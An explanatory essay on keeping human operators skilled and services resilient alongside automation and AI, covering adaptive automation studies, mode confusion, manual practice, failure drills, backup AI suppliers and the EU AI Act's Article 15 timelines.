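Adaptive automation moves tasks between the person and the machine during operation. In *Dynamic decision aiding*, Hilburn describes it as a reallocation of responsibility triggered by workload. A person's results or heart rate can also be the trigger, and the machine can take over all or part of a task. Lagu compares these options in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*. According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, the aim is to keep the person's workload within a suitable range, because attention slips when there is too little to do.

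In principle, adaptive automation gives an organisation the machine's help at busy times and a practised person the rest of the time. But the automation can fail when traffic is at its peak, so managers still have to limit traffic to what the fallback can handle. Adaptive automation can improve performance during a failure only by keeping the person more alert and less rusty.

The best-known evidence for this is Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's (1996) *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. As in the 1993 experiment on complacency, people did two tasks by hand while an imperfect automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They worked for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. The comparison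 groups kept the automation throughout.

All the groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running again. The drawback was that people had to do an additional task by hand for ten of the 90 minutes, though the second version required this only of those who needed it.

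In a later experiment, *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) gave four groups a similar return to manual control and left a fifth without one, but found no significant effect. The experiment was mainly meant to compare an old and a new version of the test software, and monitoring performance differed significantly between the two. With 60 participants divided among so many conditions, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from manual control, but the results suggest that a screen's layout may matter as much as who is in control. Mustapha Mouloua worked on both this study and the earlier one, so a rival's scepticism does not explain the difference in their findings.

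Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The average benefit, in the same standardised units as the meta-analysis of human-AI teams, was about 0.35 for task performance, 0.30 for safety and handling failures, and 0.50 for workload. These estimates are encouraging but rough. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 either way, so Johnson probably rounded them heavily. The safety figure also combines people's responses to failures with situation awareness scores, and a comparison with manual work cannot show that adapting is better than leaving the automation on.

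None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive support. Hilburn adds that the early evidence came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. A person who resumes monitoring a set of gauges sees their readings straight away, but an official who decides applications without the AI for an hour may learn nothing about its mistakes.

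### When the switch is the problem

Every design that changes who is in control adds the risk that the change will go wrong. If four functions can each belong to the person or the machine, there are 16 possible arrangements. Mode confusion occurs when the person is mistaken about which arrangement is in effect. They may leave a task undone because they think the machine is doing it, or work against a machine they think is off. Johnson reports warnings in several studies that people might not take over when they need to, because they expect the automation to cope.

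Better displays can reduce the problem. Edwards and Lee describe a new autopilot that led pilots to make more errors, such as selecting the wrong altitude. Researchers traced most of the errors to the pilots' interface, and changing it reduced them significantly. For adaptive systems, Johnson recommends showing who has control and why it changed, and letting the person overrule the change quickly. A designer could also make the machine keep a task until the person confirms that they have taken it over. That works for a queue of applications, but not for an autopilot that can no longer fly the aircraft.

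A badly chosen trigger can make control bounce back and forth between the person and the machine. Suppose the machine takes over a task worth 30 points of workload whenever the person's load rises above 80, and returns it when the load falls below 80. At a load of 85, the machine takes the task and the load drops to 55, so the machine returns the task and the load goes back to 85. The usual fix is to set the two thresholds well apart, perhaps returning the task only when the load is below 40. The person then goes longer without doing the task, so they get less of the practice the design was meant to provide.

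The switch can also fail to act or act when it should not. Let *r* be the chance that the machine is working, *b* the chance that the fallback succeeds, *s* the chance that the switch operates when the machine has failed, and *u* the chance that it takes control away from a machine that is working. The function succeeds with probability

*r*(1 − *u* + *ub*) + (1 − *r*)*sb*.

With *r* = 0.99 and *b* and *s* both 0.9, a switch that never acts needlessly (*u* = 0) raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.8 per cent. If it takes control from a working machine 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 98.8 per cent, which is worse than having no fallback. The fallback helps only if *u* is below about 8 per cent. False alarms have such a large effect because the machine works 99 times as often as it fails, and each false alarm replaces a working machine with a less reliable fallback.

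### Practising by hand

An organisation can schedule manual work by the clock instead of using clever triggers. In *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*, Lyu, Li and Lee had 26 students fly a simulated Cessna between Hong Kong and Guangzhou twice, once in each direction. On one flight, the autopilot flew until the engine stopped at 42 minutes. The other was the same except that the students flew by hand for two minutes at 10 minutes and again at 30. Half the students did the flight with manual periods first.

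After the engine stopped, the students had to keep the aircraft level until it landed. Those who had just flown by hand rolled less than the others, with an average angle of 6.4 degrees instead of 9.2, and their roll and pitch varied about half as much. Average pitch did not differ significantly. During the automated part of the cruise, students looked at the attitude indicator more than twice as often if their flight included manual spells.

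Four minutes of manual flying is a small sacrifice for steadier control in an emergency. But the three significant results only narrowly met the usual threshold (*p* between 0.027 and 0.041), and the last period of manual flying ended about ten minutes before the engine failed. The benefit may have been a warm-up effect, which would not help a pilot whose last manual flight was a month ago. The students also had reason to expect an emergency on the second flight.

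The break-even rule gives a rough limit on how much practice is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a more reliable machine failed 0.5 per cent of the time, but lack of practice raised the loss per hour of failure from 40 to 100 units. If regular practice brought the loss back to 40, it would save 0.3 units per hour of operation. Since each hour of working by hand gives up the automation's routine gain of 2 units, practice would be worthwhile for up to about 15 per cent of the time. If the machine failed only 0.05 per cent of the time, the limit would be 1.5 per cent, or 36 minutes in a 40-hour week.

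Manual practice disrupts normal work less when managers schedule it for quiet hours or use a simulator. A controller who separates eight aircraft by hand on a quiet night keeps some of the skill, but learns little about handling 20 in a storm. Simulators can reproduce the storm without endangering anyone, but they require equipment and staff time. Doctors and officials can practise by regularly deciding a share of their cases before seeing the AI's answer. They lose less this way than by working without the AI, because they can still use its answer afterwards.

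### Failure drills

Practice keeps people's skills up, while a drill tests whether the whole arrangement works, including the alarm, the switch, the backup equipment and the staff's instructions. Without drills, a backup can break unnoticed long before anybody needs it, like the reserve slide in the Boeing 737's rudder control. A backup that breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average will be out of action about 5 per cent of the time if staff test it yearly, and about 0.4 per cent of the time if they test it monthly. If nobody tests it, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will have broken within ten years.

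These figures assume that the test finds every fault and does no harm. A drill has to resemble real conditions closely, which Microsoft's load tests before the November outage did not, but a closer resemblance also makes the drill more likely to disrupt the live service. An operator who cuts off a working server at the daily peak learns whether the others can carry its load, and customers suffer the disruption if they cannot. It makes sense to begin at quiet times, with a quick way to undo the change, and move to busier hours only after the simpler drills succeed.

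An outage is the easiest AI failure to rehearse, because staff can turn the system off. They also need to practise noticing wrong answers, and planted errors can give them that practice. Somebody then has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors reach a patient or an applicant. If the planted errors are all of one type, reviewers may become better at spotting them than real ones.

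### A second AI supplier and a way to work without AI

A company can arrange for another supplier's model to take over when its usual one is unavailable. The outages of 3 September 2026 showed that several suppliers can fail on the same morning, so the company also needs a procedure for working without any of them.

Suppose 20 officials using AI decide 1,000 applications a day, and each can decide eight a day by hand. During a one-day outage, they can decide only 160, leaving 840 waiting. If the office can normally manage 1,050 a day, it will need about 17 working days to clear the backlog. If a second supplier guaranteed enough capacity for half the work, ten officials could decide 500 applications with AI while the other ten decided 80 by hand. The backlog would then be 420 and take about eight days to clear. In either case, the manual procedure needs its own ranking of which applications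 cannot wait. Staff also need the authority to decide and a way to access the files without the AI.

The capacity guarantee is the expensive part, because the office pays for it every day. A cheaper contract without the guarantee may be worth little in a general outage, when other customers want the same capacity. The second model may also behave differently from the first. Instructions written for one model can produce worse results from another, and reviewers who have learned where the first model tends to go wrong may look for errors in the wrong places.

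Sending a small share of ordinary work to the second supplier would reveal most of these problems early. If that supplier handles 5 per cent of the applications and is two percentage points less accurate, the office makes about one extra mistake a day, but it knows that the connection works and how accurate the second model is on the office's own cases. Testing whether the supplier could take half the load at a few minutes' notice still needs a drill.

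### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will require high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and calls for technical and organisational measures to that end. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but providers can choose a different method.

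Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits. A system can stop safely without degrading gracefully. An AI that halts cleanly and leaves 1,000 applications to officials who can decide only 160 seems to fit the recital's description, although most of the service has collapsed. The reference to organisational measures could cover staffing and drills, but Article 15 mentions neither. It requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how well people manage when the system stops.

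Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The original timetable would have brought all the Act's rules into application by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 now applies from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and decisions on public benefits.
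- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives 2 August 2028 as the date for completing the main stages. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs an AI in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for about three years before Article 15 applied.

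Air traffic control comes under separate aviation law. The European Union regulation requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. How much redundancy a controller's software needs will depend on those rules.

### Paying every day for a rare benefit

Optimisers have little reason to object to planned degraded modes, because Glaß and colleagues added failures to the quantities their search optimises. Optimisers would judge practice, drills and second suppliers by the break-even rule and cut them back as machines became more reliable. Defenders of redundancy would put more trust in a second supplier and a manual procedure, since each is a separate way to get the work done. They would worry about designs that depend on one observer or one trigger, however efficient the result.

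Resilience engineers would object that a fixed ranking covers only the failures its designer imagined. A function listed as a comfort may turn out to be vital, as a shower room did at Mackay Memorial. They would want staff to have the authority to change the order and to practise in drills that include surprises. An optimiser could reply that staff who improvise can also drop the wrong function, and that a ranking made calmly in advance will usually be better than one made in a crisis. A design can address both concerns by making the plan the default and allowing somebody on duty to depart from it.

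All three need someone to pay for a benefit that appears only in failures. The slower manual hours, the second contract and the drills that interrupt work appear in every month's figures. If serious failures happen at random once in five years on average, a manager who stays in the job for three years has a 55 per cent chance of never seeing one. Most such managers would see cancelling the whole programme as a pure saving.

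Drills are a partial answer because they produce a result before a disaster happens. If the benefits office decided 220 applications in last year's drill and 160 in this year's, its manager can report the decline alongside the routine figures and use it to ask for more practice. The result will still overstate how well the office would do in a real disaster if everyone knew the date of the drill and came in rested.
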